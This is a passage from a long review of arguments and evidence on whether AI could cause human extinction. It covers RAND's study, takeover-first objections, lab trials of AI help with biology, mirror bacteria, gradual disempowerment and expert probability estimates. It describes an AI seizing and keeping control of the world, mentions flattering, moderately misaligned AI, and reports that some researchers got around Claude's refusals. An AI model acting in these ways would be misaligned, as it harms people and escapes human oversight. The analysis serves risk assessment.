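Vermeer recommends measures that would help even if AI never became dangerous: fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the strongest heat-trapping gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. He rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The measures follow from the study, but his rejection of a shutdown doesn't, because deciding whether AI's benefits outweigh the risk requires an estimate of that risk, which his team chose not to make.

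### The objection that AI could take control first

The Existential Risk Observatory published the most detailed reply a month later, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that the RAND team tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone directly, although conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million. An AI might likewise need to do only enough damage to make resistance look pointless, or it might use propaganda and hired help and meet no resistance. Once in control, it could kill everyone by any method, over any length of time.

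If the premise is true, the study is much less reassuring. The survivors in RAND's pathogen scenario live because they can hide until the AI breaks down. A system with permanent control of the world's industry could search for them for centuries and try one method after another. It also would not need to hide its chemical plants.

One reader objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone. Another complained that the Observatory had not named a method that RAND had missed. He argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so a critic should be able to give one concrete example. The Observatory replied that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. It cited past genocides as proof that this takes little technology.

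The Dutch example partly supports both sides. During the occupation, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which shows how much easier mass killing becomes after a surrender. About a quarter survived, many because neighbours hid them, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army could come to the rescue.

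The Observatory has shown that RAND left out an important route to extinction, but not that the route is likely. It assumes that AI takes control and keeps it, which the RAND team didn't examine, and says that extinction could follow "if desired" without explaining why an AI would desire it. The takeover and the later killing need separate arguments. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that we learn little about the overall risk from blocking one pathway until someone has examined the alternatives, which is a reason not to read too much into RAND's result on nuclear weapons.

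### The objection that nobody can list a smarter opponent's methods

The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It says the team was trying to predict the thoughts of something far more intelligent than themselves. Russell made the same point more generally in his remark about chimpanzees.

The objection is weaker against limits that don't depend on intelligence. Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but it can't checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop, because no checkmate position exists with those pieces. Similarly, no amount of planning would let an AI get 15 billion tonnes of soot from cities that contain only enough material for 150 million. RAND's finding about today's nuclear arsenals rests on a limit of this kind, so it would hold even if the AI were as capable as Yudkowsky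 and Soares fear.

However, an AI could have more warheads built or develop new methods. These might include the nanotechnology that Vermeer says some people expect a superintelligence to use, or something nobody has thought of. The study examined three known methods, so it can't rule out others. New developments could more easily undermine his team's findings on pathogens, since these depend on what an AI could design and how well people could hide from it.

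The objection also makes the case for extinction harder to assess. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that warnings of human extinction from AI are mostly comparatively vague. If critics can always appeal to a method that nobody can describe, no study of methods could ever reassure them. The RAND study is most useful because it gives both sides specifics to check, such as the number of survivors, the tonnes of gas and the machines an AI would need to keep running without humans.

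## Evidence on AI help with biological weapons

Warnings about AI and biological weapons often merge four claims:

1. AI answers questions about biology well.
2. AI helps a person do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do.
3. AI enables an attack that kills many people.
4. AI enables an attack that kills everyone.

Researchers have run experiments on the first two steps. No AI-enabled attack of either kind has happened, and success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the next. Someone who gets good answers may still fail in the laboratory, and most people who succeed there don't want to hurt anyone.

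### Answering questions and writing plans

The claim about answering questions is well supported. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance. Models have improved so much since then that they now score about the same on many of these tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions, which in theory matter most for real risks.

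AI also helps beginners with work they can do at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Earlier studies of people planning attacks on paper found little or no benefit, but they used much weaker models, such as GPT-4. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

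The newest trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), was also a planning exercise. Reflection asked a few novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus, some with its new model, Beam, and some with an existing model, Kimi K3, to learn whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. Because everyone had AI, the trial can't show how either model compares with having no AI. Reflection says the results are not statistically significant and that nobody tested whether the plans would work.

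### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only internet access.

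The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Together, these tasks model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

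Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at keeping cells alive (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though a gap that size could be chance. AI users also got further on average, and their group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

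*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which novices were asked to make bacteria produce a test protein. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies were either very short or had no more than ten participants, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### What the interval means

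Only nine of the 153 people finished, which is too few for a useful comparison. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose that 20 novices in 100 would complete some task using only the internet. With AI, the best estimate is about 28:

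- 20 × 0.74 = about 15
- 20 × 1.42 = about 28
- 20 × 2.62 = about 52

AI might therefore make novices slightly worse, or it might more than double their success. The model puts the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5%. It would be wrong to report this as proof that AI helps, since the interval includes 1, which means no effect. It would be just as wrong to report it as proof that AI doesn't. The researchers also added this analysis after the planned comparison turned out to be uninformative, so it deserves a bit less weight. The planned comparison gave a ratio of 0.79 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.)

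The trial was big enough to detect the difference its designers expected, from an 18.8% success rate without AI to 40.4% with it. At the rates observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

The trial also measured AI's effect on a typical novice, but an attack might need only one unusual person. If AI turned one novice in a thousand into a competent virologist and did nothing for the rest, a trial of this size would almost certainly miss it. Hong and colleagues didn't test experts or teams, and they supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

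### Wrong advice from old models

Many people took the result as evidence that biology depends on hands-on skill, which text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which was another reason for the failures.

Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 succeeded (21%). But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the laboratory could be as high as 41%. The people who chose correctly may have been better at laboratory work, in which case fewer than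 41% of the others would have succeeded even with perfect advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's models are now more than a year old. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's models, although it is good evidence about those available in the summer of 2025.

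Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. According to the METR post, such trials lag behind new models because they are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. The post recommends a trial every six months.

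### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own models

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design a novel weapon.

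Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI first applied its comparable level, called High, to biology in July 2025, as a precaution for ChatGPT agent. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

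These classifications determine which safeguards a model gets, and a company can apply one without measuring any benefit to a would-be attacker. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Claude Opus 4 was later one of the models in Active Site's trial, where AI made no clear difference to whether participants finished. The precaution was still reasonable, because a company has to decide on safeguards before anyone has time to run an eight-week trial.

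Hardly anyone outside the companies has checked these judgements. A group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but it used only public evidence. It noted that Anthropic relies heavily on labour-intensive tests, and it knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. METR tested Anthropic's models, but the testing Anthropic mentions concerned a different conclusion. The UK has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could become an independent check. But OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million towards it, twice what the government is providing, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

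### From laboratory skill to an attack

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratory, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. Sceptics can cite this to argue that knowledge isn't enough. But a good adviser might have spotted the cult's mistakes, and people worry that AI could give that kind of advice.

Eric Xing also compares assembling biological parts to building a Lego model without instructions. If it were easy, he told CNN in the report that Scripps News republished, designing drugs would be easy too. Active Site's trial fits his view, since most participants failed even though they were given the materials. In the same CNN report, MIRI's Nate Soares suggests that a self-improving AI might not need a human helper, because it could make organisms in an automated laboratory. No AI agent is publicly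 known to have started a weapons project or made a dangerous pathogen unsupervised, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that it's unwise to rely on attackers being clumsy, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They are right that inexperience is a poor safeguard, since anyone can practise. But even a skilled attacker would still need to obtain the materials and avoid detection.

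AI may help experts more than novices. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a Guardian report, quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI "amplifies" existing expertise. It also describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, of researchers trying to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around Claude's refusals. The researchers' intentions are unclear, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, so the result doesn't show that AI could design one dangerous to people.

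In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect laboratory skill to the risk of a disaster. They asked 77 people about Active Site's trial before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

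Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of AI users finished, against 5% of the others. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to roughly double that risk, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain. These estimates are guesses, but they suggest how far the evidence for claim 2 also supports claim 3.

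### Whether disease can end a species

RAND could not rule out human extinction from a pathogen, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive. Direct evidence on whether disease can drive a species to extinction has to come from other animals.

The worst known case is chytrid, a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Max Lambert and colleagues objected the next year that the evidence for many of these species was missing or impossible to reproduce, and Scheele's team defended its conclusions. The total may be too high, but *The Multifaceted Importance of Amphibians* reports that chytrid has caused declines and extinctions even in protected habitats that people had left intact. *Expanding Distribution of Lethal Amphibian Fungus Batrachochytrium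 salamandrivorans in Europe* reports that a related fungus reduced one Dutch population of fire salamanders by 99.9% within seven years of its presumed arrival, though the species survives elsewhere.

Mammals have died out from disease too. Maclear's rat lived only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, and vanished within about a decade of black rats arriving by ship in 1899. Researchers later found traces of a blood parasite in specimens collected after the ship came, but not in earlier ones.

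Such cases are rare among known extinctions. In 2006 Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty looked at 833 plant and animal species that had died out since 1500 and found disease listed as a cause, usually alongside others, for fewer than 4%. Adding all of Scheele's 90 presumed extinctions would raise the share to about 13%. Disease may also be undercounted, because few people examined sick animals in the earlier centuries of that period.

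Disease rarely drives a species extinct because, as animals become scarce, each sick one meets fewer healthy ones, and the outbreak usually stops before the last animal dies. Chytrid can persist even as a vulnerable species dies out because it infects hundreds of species, some of which carry it without dying. It can also spread through water without contact between animals, as *Application of Disinfectants for Environmental Control of a Lethal Amphibian Pathogen* explains.

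A disease is much less likely to wipe out humanity than a frog species confined to one mountain, because people are numerous, widely scattered and able to avoid each other deliberately. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. If everyone cut their contacts by more than about 93%, each infected person would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would shrink. People can also develop vaccines, and their genes vary enough that some might resist a disease that killed most others.

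Some of these advantages have limits. Aeroplanes can carry an infection to every continent within days, and a disease that spread for months before causing symptoms would reach many people before they knew to hide. Isolated groups need food and would eventually have to come out. If the pathogen survived in wild animals, it could still be there when they did. A designer who wanted to kill everyone would look for these properties, so the risk may be greater than the history of natural diseases suggests. But nobody has shown that one pathogen could combine them all, and AI's success at answering biology questions doesn't show that one could.

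### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) that bacteria built entirely from mirror-image molecules might escape many of the usual limits on disease. Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. For example, all known life makes proteins from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

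Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, and may fail to notice or destroy invaders whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and predators might be unable to digest it. It could then multiply in soil and water as well as inside people, animals and plants. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes the 300-page technical report behind the warning, which says that mirror organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction".

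Mirror bacteria would resemble the chytrid fungus more than influenza, because they would have many hosts and could also live outside them. Isolation wouldn't protect people from contaminated soil, and the crops and livestock they needed might be dying too. A mirror bacterium is therefore one of the few proposed pathogens that could plausibly threaten people and a large share of other species at once.

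However, the case rests on reasoning from known biology, since nobody has made a mirror bacterium. One might grow too slowly to do much harm, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Two of the scientists estimate in Think Global Health that people could build one within 10 to 30 years. Some signatories of the warning had spent years working towards building one, and they now ask others not to do so.

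Creating mirror bacteria wouldn't require AI, and the scientists' case for danger depends on what the bacteria would do once they existed, whoever or whatever designed them. AI could speed up their creation by helping to design mirror-image molecules or plan experiments, and an AI system with the goal of killing everyone might choose this method. But there is little evidence that AI makes this danger easier to exploit. In a small 2025 trial by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, biologists with AI help did slightly worse than those without it at predicting what mirror bacteria would do, though the difference could have been chance. Building a complete mirror cell would still take a skilled laboratory years, which gives governments and funders time to stop it.

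## The argument that people could lose their hold on society gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that would be easier to miss than a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI takeover. People might notice it only when it was too late. In this scenario, companies, governments and ordinary users hand work and decisions to AI because it is better or cheaper than people. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Each handover may look sensible, but together they could leave people unable to influence their societies, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves.

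The six researchers include David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. They also published a shorter version, *Position*, as a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference. They support their argument with reasoning and historical comparison, not experiments.

### Why economies and governments serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which limits the damage it can do.

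Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than votes, though it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI could remove that need. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did the same would fear falling behind its enemies. People who expect AI to take over a job may also stop training for it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

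### A government that no longer needs its workers

In a made-up example, a government collects 100 units of tax a year, mostly from workers. AI then takes over most jobs, the economy grows, and revenue doubles, but nearly all of it now comes from companies that run on AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers | 85 | 10 |
| Tax from companies | 15 | 190 |
| Tax lost if half the workers strike for a year | 42.5 | 5 |
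| Money saved by cutting schools and clinics | 10 | 10 |
| Tax lost because those cuts make workers 15% less productive | 12.75 | 1.5 |

Before the change, cutting schools and clinics costs the government 2.75 units a year more than it saves. Afterwards, the same cut leaves the government 8.5 units better off. It can afford these services more easily than before, but it no longer has a financial reason to keep them. A strike would have cost the government over 40% of its revenue before the change, but costs it 2.5% afterwards.

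The other institutions then weaken people's influence too. Companies that pay 95% of the taxes can win concessions by threatening to leave and spend money persuading the public that replacing workers is normal. The government could share out the new wealth, but people would then depend for their income on a state that hardly depends on them. If they protested, automated police would carry out orders that human officers sometimes refuse.

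The table leaves out elections, which could keep the schools open. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote. This is good reason to doubt that governments look after only the people whose labour they need. But these countries still need the labour of nearly everyone else, so their treatment of pensioners doesn't show how a government would treat a whole population whose labour it didn't need.

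### What oil-rich states can and can't tell us

The closest real example is the rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Studies disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that it tended to. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and in 2011 reported no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. If they are right, the effect of AI income on democracy could depend heavily on whether the state or private owners collect it.

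Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Countries that already have strong elections and courts when AI arrives may also stay democratic. But even a state that lives on oil revenue needs people. Qatar relies on foreign workers, who make up most of its population, and every oil state needs human soldiers. AI might remove the need for workers and soldiers too, so its effect on politics could be stronger than oil's.

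Rentier states are much weaker evidence for extinction. Qatar's citizens have little political power, but they have free health care and live to about 80 on average. Equatorial Guinea is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it has earned billions from oil while most of its people have stayed poor, but its population has still grown.

### Jobs, wages and delegated decisions so far

Kulveit and colleagues say that workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, although the dataset they cite starts in 1950. On a narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since 1947. Most of the fall since 2000 came before 2015, so chatbots can't have caused most of it.

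There is some evidence that AI has affected hiring. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the gap, though the economists tried to rule these out. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official pay records and found that chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by no more than a percent or two. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents became much more capable.

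Neither result shows people losing influence over their societies. A young programmer who can't find a job still has a vote, and may find other work. Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI spreads and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task, so wages would be a poor early warning.

Delegation of decisions to AI is harder to measure. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions about public contracts. People also already use AI to oversee AI. The METR investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack left much of the reading to AI models. Kulveit and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their warning.

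But delegating decisions to AI disempowers people only if they can't take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost any realistic way to restore their influence. To track movement towards that point, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the money it spends unsupervised, and its role in drafting laws. Nobody seems to publish reliable national figures for any of these.

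### A single catastrophe or an accumulation of harms

Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different slow danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In what she calls an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with a *decisive* catastrophe, which results from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning on people.

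In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust hinders repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and society collapses. The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe could instead end with a booming economy and a working electricity supply.

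Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a shock to spread, but it gives little reason to think nobody could recover, since the world economy was growing again in 2021. Her argument is about existential catastrophe, which could happen without everyone dying. To cause extinction, the wars in her scenario would have to reach isolated communities, and RAND's study suggests that would be hard.

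### From lost influence to lost lives

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because companies stop making things that only people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns this into a flowchart, in which AI displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

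Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that AI could permanently disempower people, which they count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. They say only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and people need a lot of resources to flourish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writing that humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

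People need far less to survive than to flourish. At 200 square metres of maize each, everyone alive could get enough food energy from about 1.7 million square kilometres, or roughly a tenth of today's cropland. They would also need water, fertilizer and a better diet. Even so, an economy would have to squeeze people very hard before none of them could eat. For everyone to die this way, all of the following would have to happen:

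1. Wages, savings, investments and benefits together no longer cover the cost of food.
2. People can't grow their own, because they have lost the land or water, or because pollution has ruined it.
3. No government, wealthy owner or AI system that could feed them does so.
4. People can't reverse this by voting, striking, rebelling or switching off the machines.
5. These conditions reach every community and last until nobody is left.

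Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms for the first four conditions but little on the fifth. Hundreds of millions of people live on small farms and grow much of their own food, so losing a wage would not starve them unless someone or something also took their land. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom the paper quotes, expects that industries able to run entirely without people could wipe out humanity through pollution, resource depletion or war. Pollution is probably the most plausible way to meet the fifth condition, because it could reach farmers who still had their land. But it would require an enormous amount of industry, and nobody has calculated how much.

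A fall in births could also end the species without killing anyone, if people came to prefer AI companions to families. If each generation were half the size of the last, the population would take 20 generations, or about 600 years, to fall from 8.3 billion to about 8,000. But groups that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population, so the decline would probably stop long before then.

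### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economic argument is incomplete. If AI replaces workers, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it. Davidson therefore expects that a small group of people will gain extreme power, rather than that everyone will lose it.

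In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud compares today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. This shows that owning nearly everything at the start doesn't guarantee lasting power. But those others were people, and the aristocrats didn't starve.

Davidson's objection is a strong argument against extinction, though it offers little reassurance to people who don't own much. A few thousand owners living in luxury would be enough for humanity to survive, and they would have the means and the motive to keep food production going. To predict extinction, the theory has to explain why even they would lose control.

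*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes letting AI systems run a new kind of corporation, accepts that these systems could come to control much of the economy, but argues that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI. People would have less control if AI systems could vote too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots gaining legal personhood and outnumbering human voters. No country is close to allowing robots to vote, and voters could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians rely on AI to write laws that neither they nor the voters understand.

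### Whether AI would warn people in time

Davidson argues that if developers make AI trustworthy, presidents and company bosses will have AI advisers that warn them if they are about to lose control. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to change course, and AI could help them negotiate. He sees no reason why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power.

Kulveit replied to this kind of argument in a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He says the most capable AI will probably serve the company or government that built it, rather than any particular citizen, and that by then weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals. This is a good answer for ordinary people, but it works less well for the leaders of those institutions, since they would be giving the AI its instructions.

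The theory may also need AI to be only moderately misaligned. A badly misaligned system might seize power suddenly, and a well-aligned one would help people avoid the decline. Davidson doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for years while millions of copies worked on improving alignment. But he suggests it could happen if customers preferred AI that flatters them and companies selling more truthful systems lost business. People would then dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. He finds this perhaps plausible but isn't convinced. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

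### Whether societies would adapt

A slow decline gives people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe forces that make matters worse and leave out those that counteract them. He thinks societies would not slide towards disaster without serious conflict, and that people's fears about AI could change its course well before the technology itself did.

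This criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes and revolutions at some length and argue that AI would make both less effective. But Jedlička is right that people have the most leverage now, while employers and armies still need them, and that the theory doesn't explain why people would wait to use that leverage until it was gone.

Kulveit answers that people keep expecting some other institution to solve the problem. Economists expect the state to redistribute wealth, political scientists trust culture to keep the state democratic, and others hope that economic policy will protect culture. Each expectation is reasonable on its own, but all three institutions would be weakening for the same reason. He is right that these safeguards could fail together, but they could also recover together, since a government that taxed AI heavily would give voters money and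 time to organize.

In a comment on Kulveit's online post of the paper, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people now regret. His comparison assumes that the people who lose power go on living comfortably.

### What slow displacement would mean for other animals

Kasirzadeh limits her paper to humanity but adds that this doesn't make other sentient beings less important. Kulveit and colleagues mention animals mainly as comparisons. For example, they liken disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they can't understand.

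This argument would probably apply to wild animals sooner than to people. Wild animals can't vote or own property, and most species depend for protection on people who fund reserves and elect governments that enforce conservation laws. If those people lost their influence, a growing economy could clear forests long before it displaced towns. A species confined to one valley might then die out while humans were still fairly comfortable. But some wild animals could benefit, because an economy that stopped producing meat for people would need much less farmland, and some of it could return to the wild.

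## Probability estimates and whether they can be trusted

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. That week Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

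Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in an AFP report that Prothom Alo published. Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN in August that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. Nobody has derived these numbers from a record of past cases or a tested model. But an informed guess can be better than an uninformed one, so calling the estimates guesses doesn't settle how much weight they deserve.

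Many of the people giving these figures also have a stake in the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably sell shares to the public soon, and some sceptics say that frightening forecasts make AI look powerful and worth investing in. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his job. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of what she says because an AI lab pays her. People should be equally suspicious when AI companies say that their products are safe.

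### What each figure refers to

Few of the figures in circulation refer to the same outcome over the same period, so most can't be compared directly. Axios points out that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control to others.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | None | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
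| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC | About 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to CNN | 10–20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A civilizational catastrophe | Not stated |
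| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |

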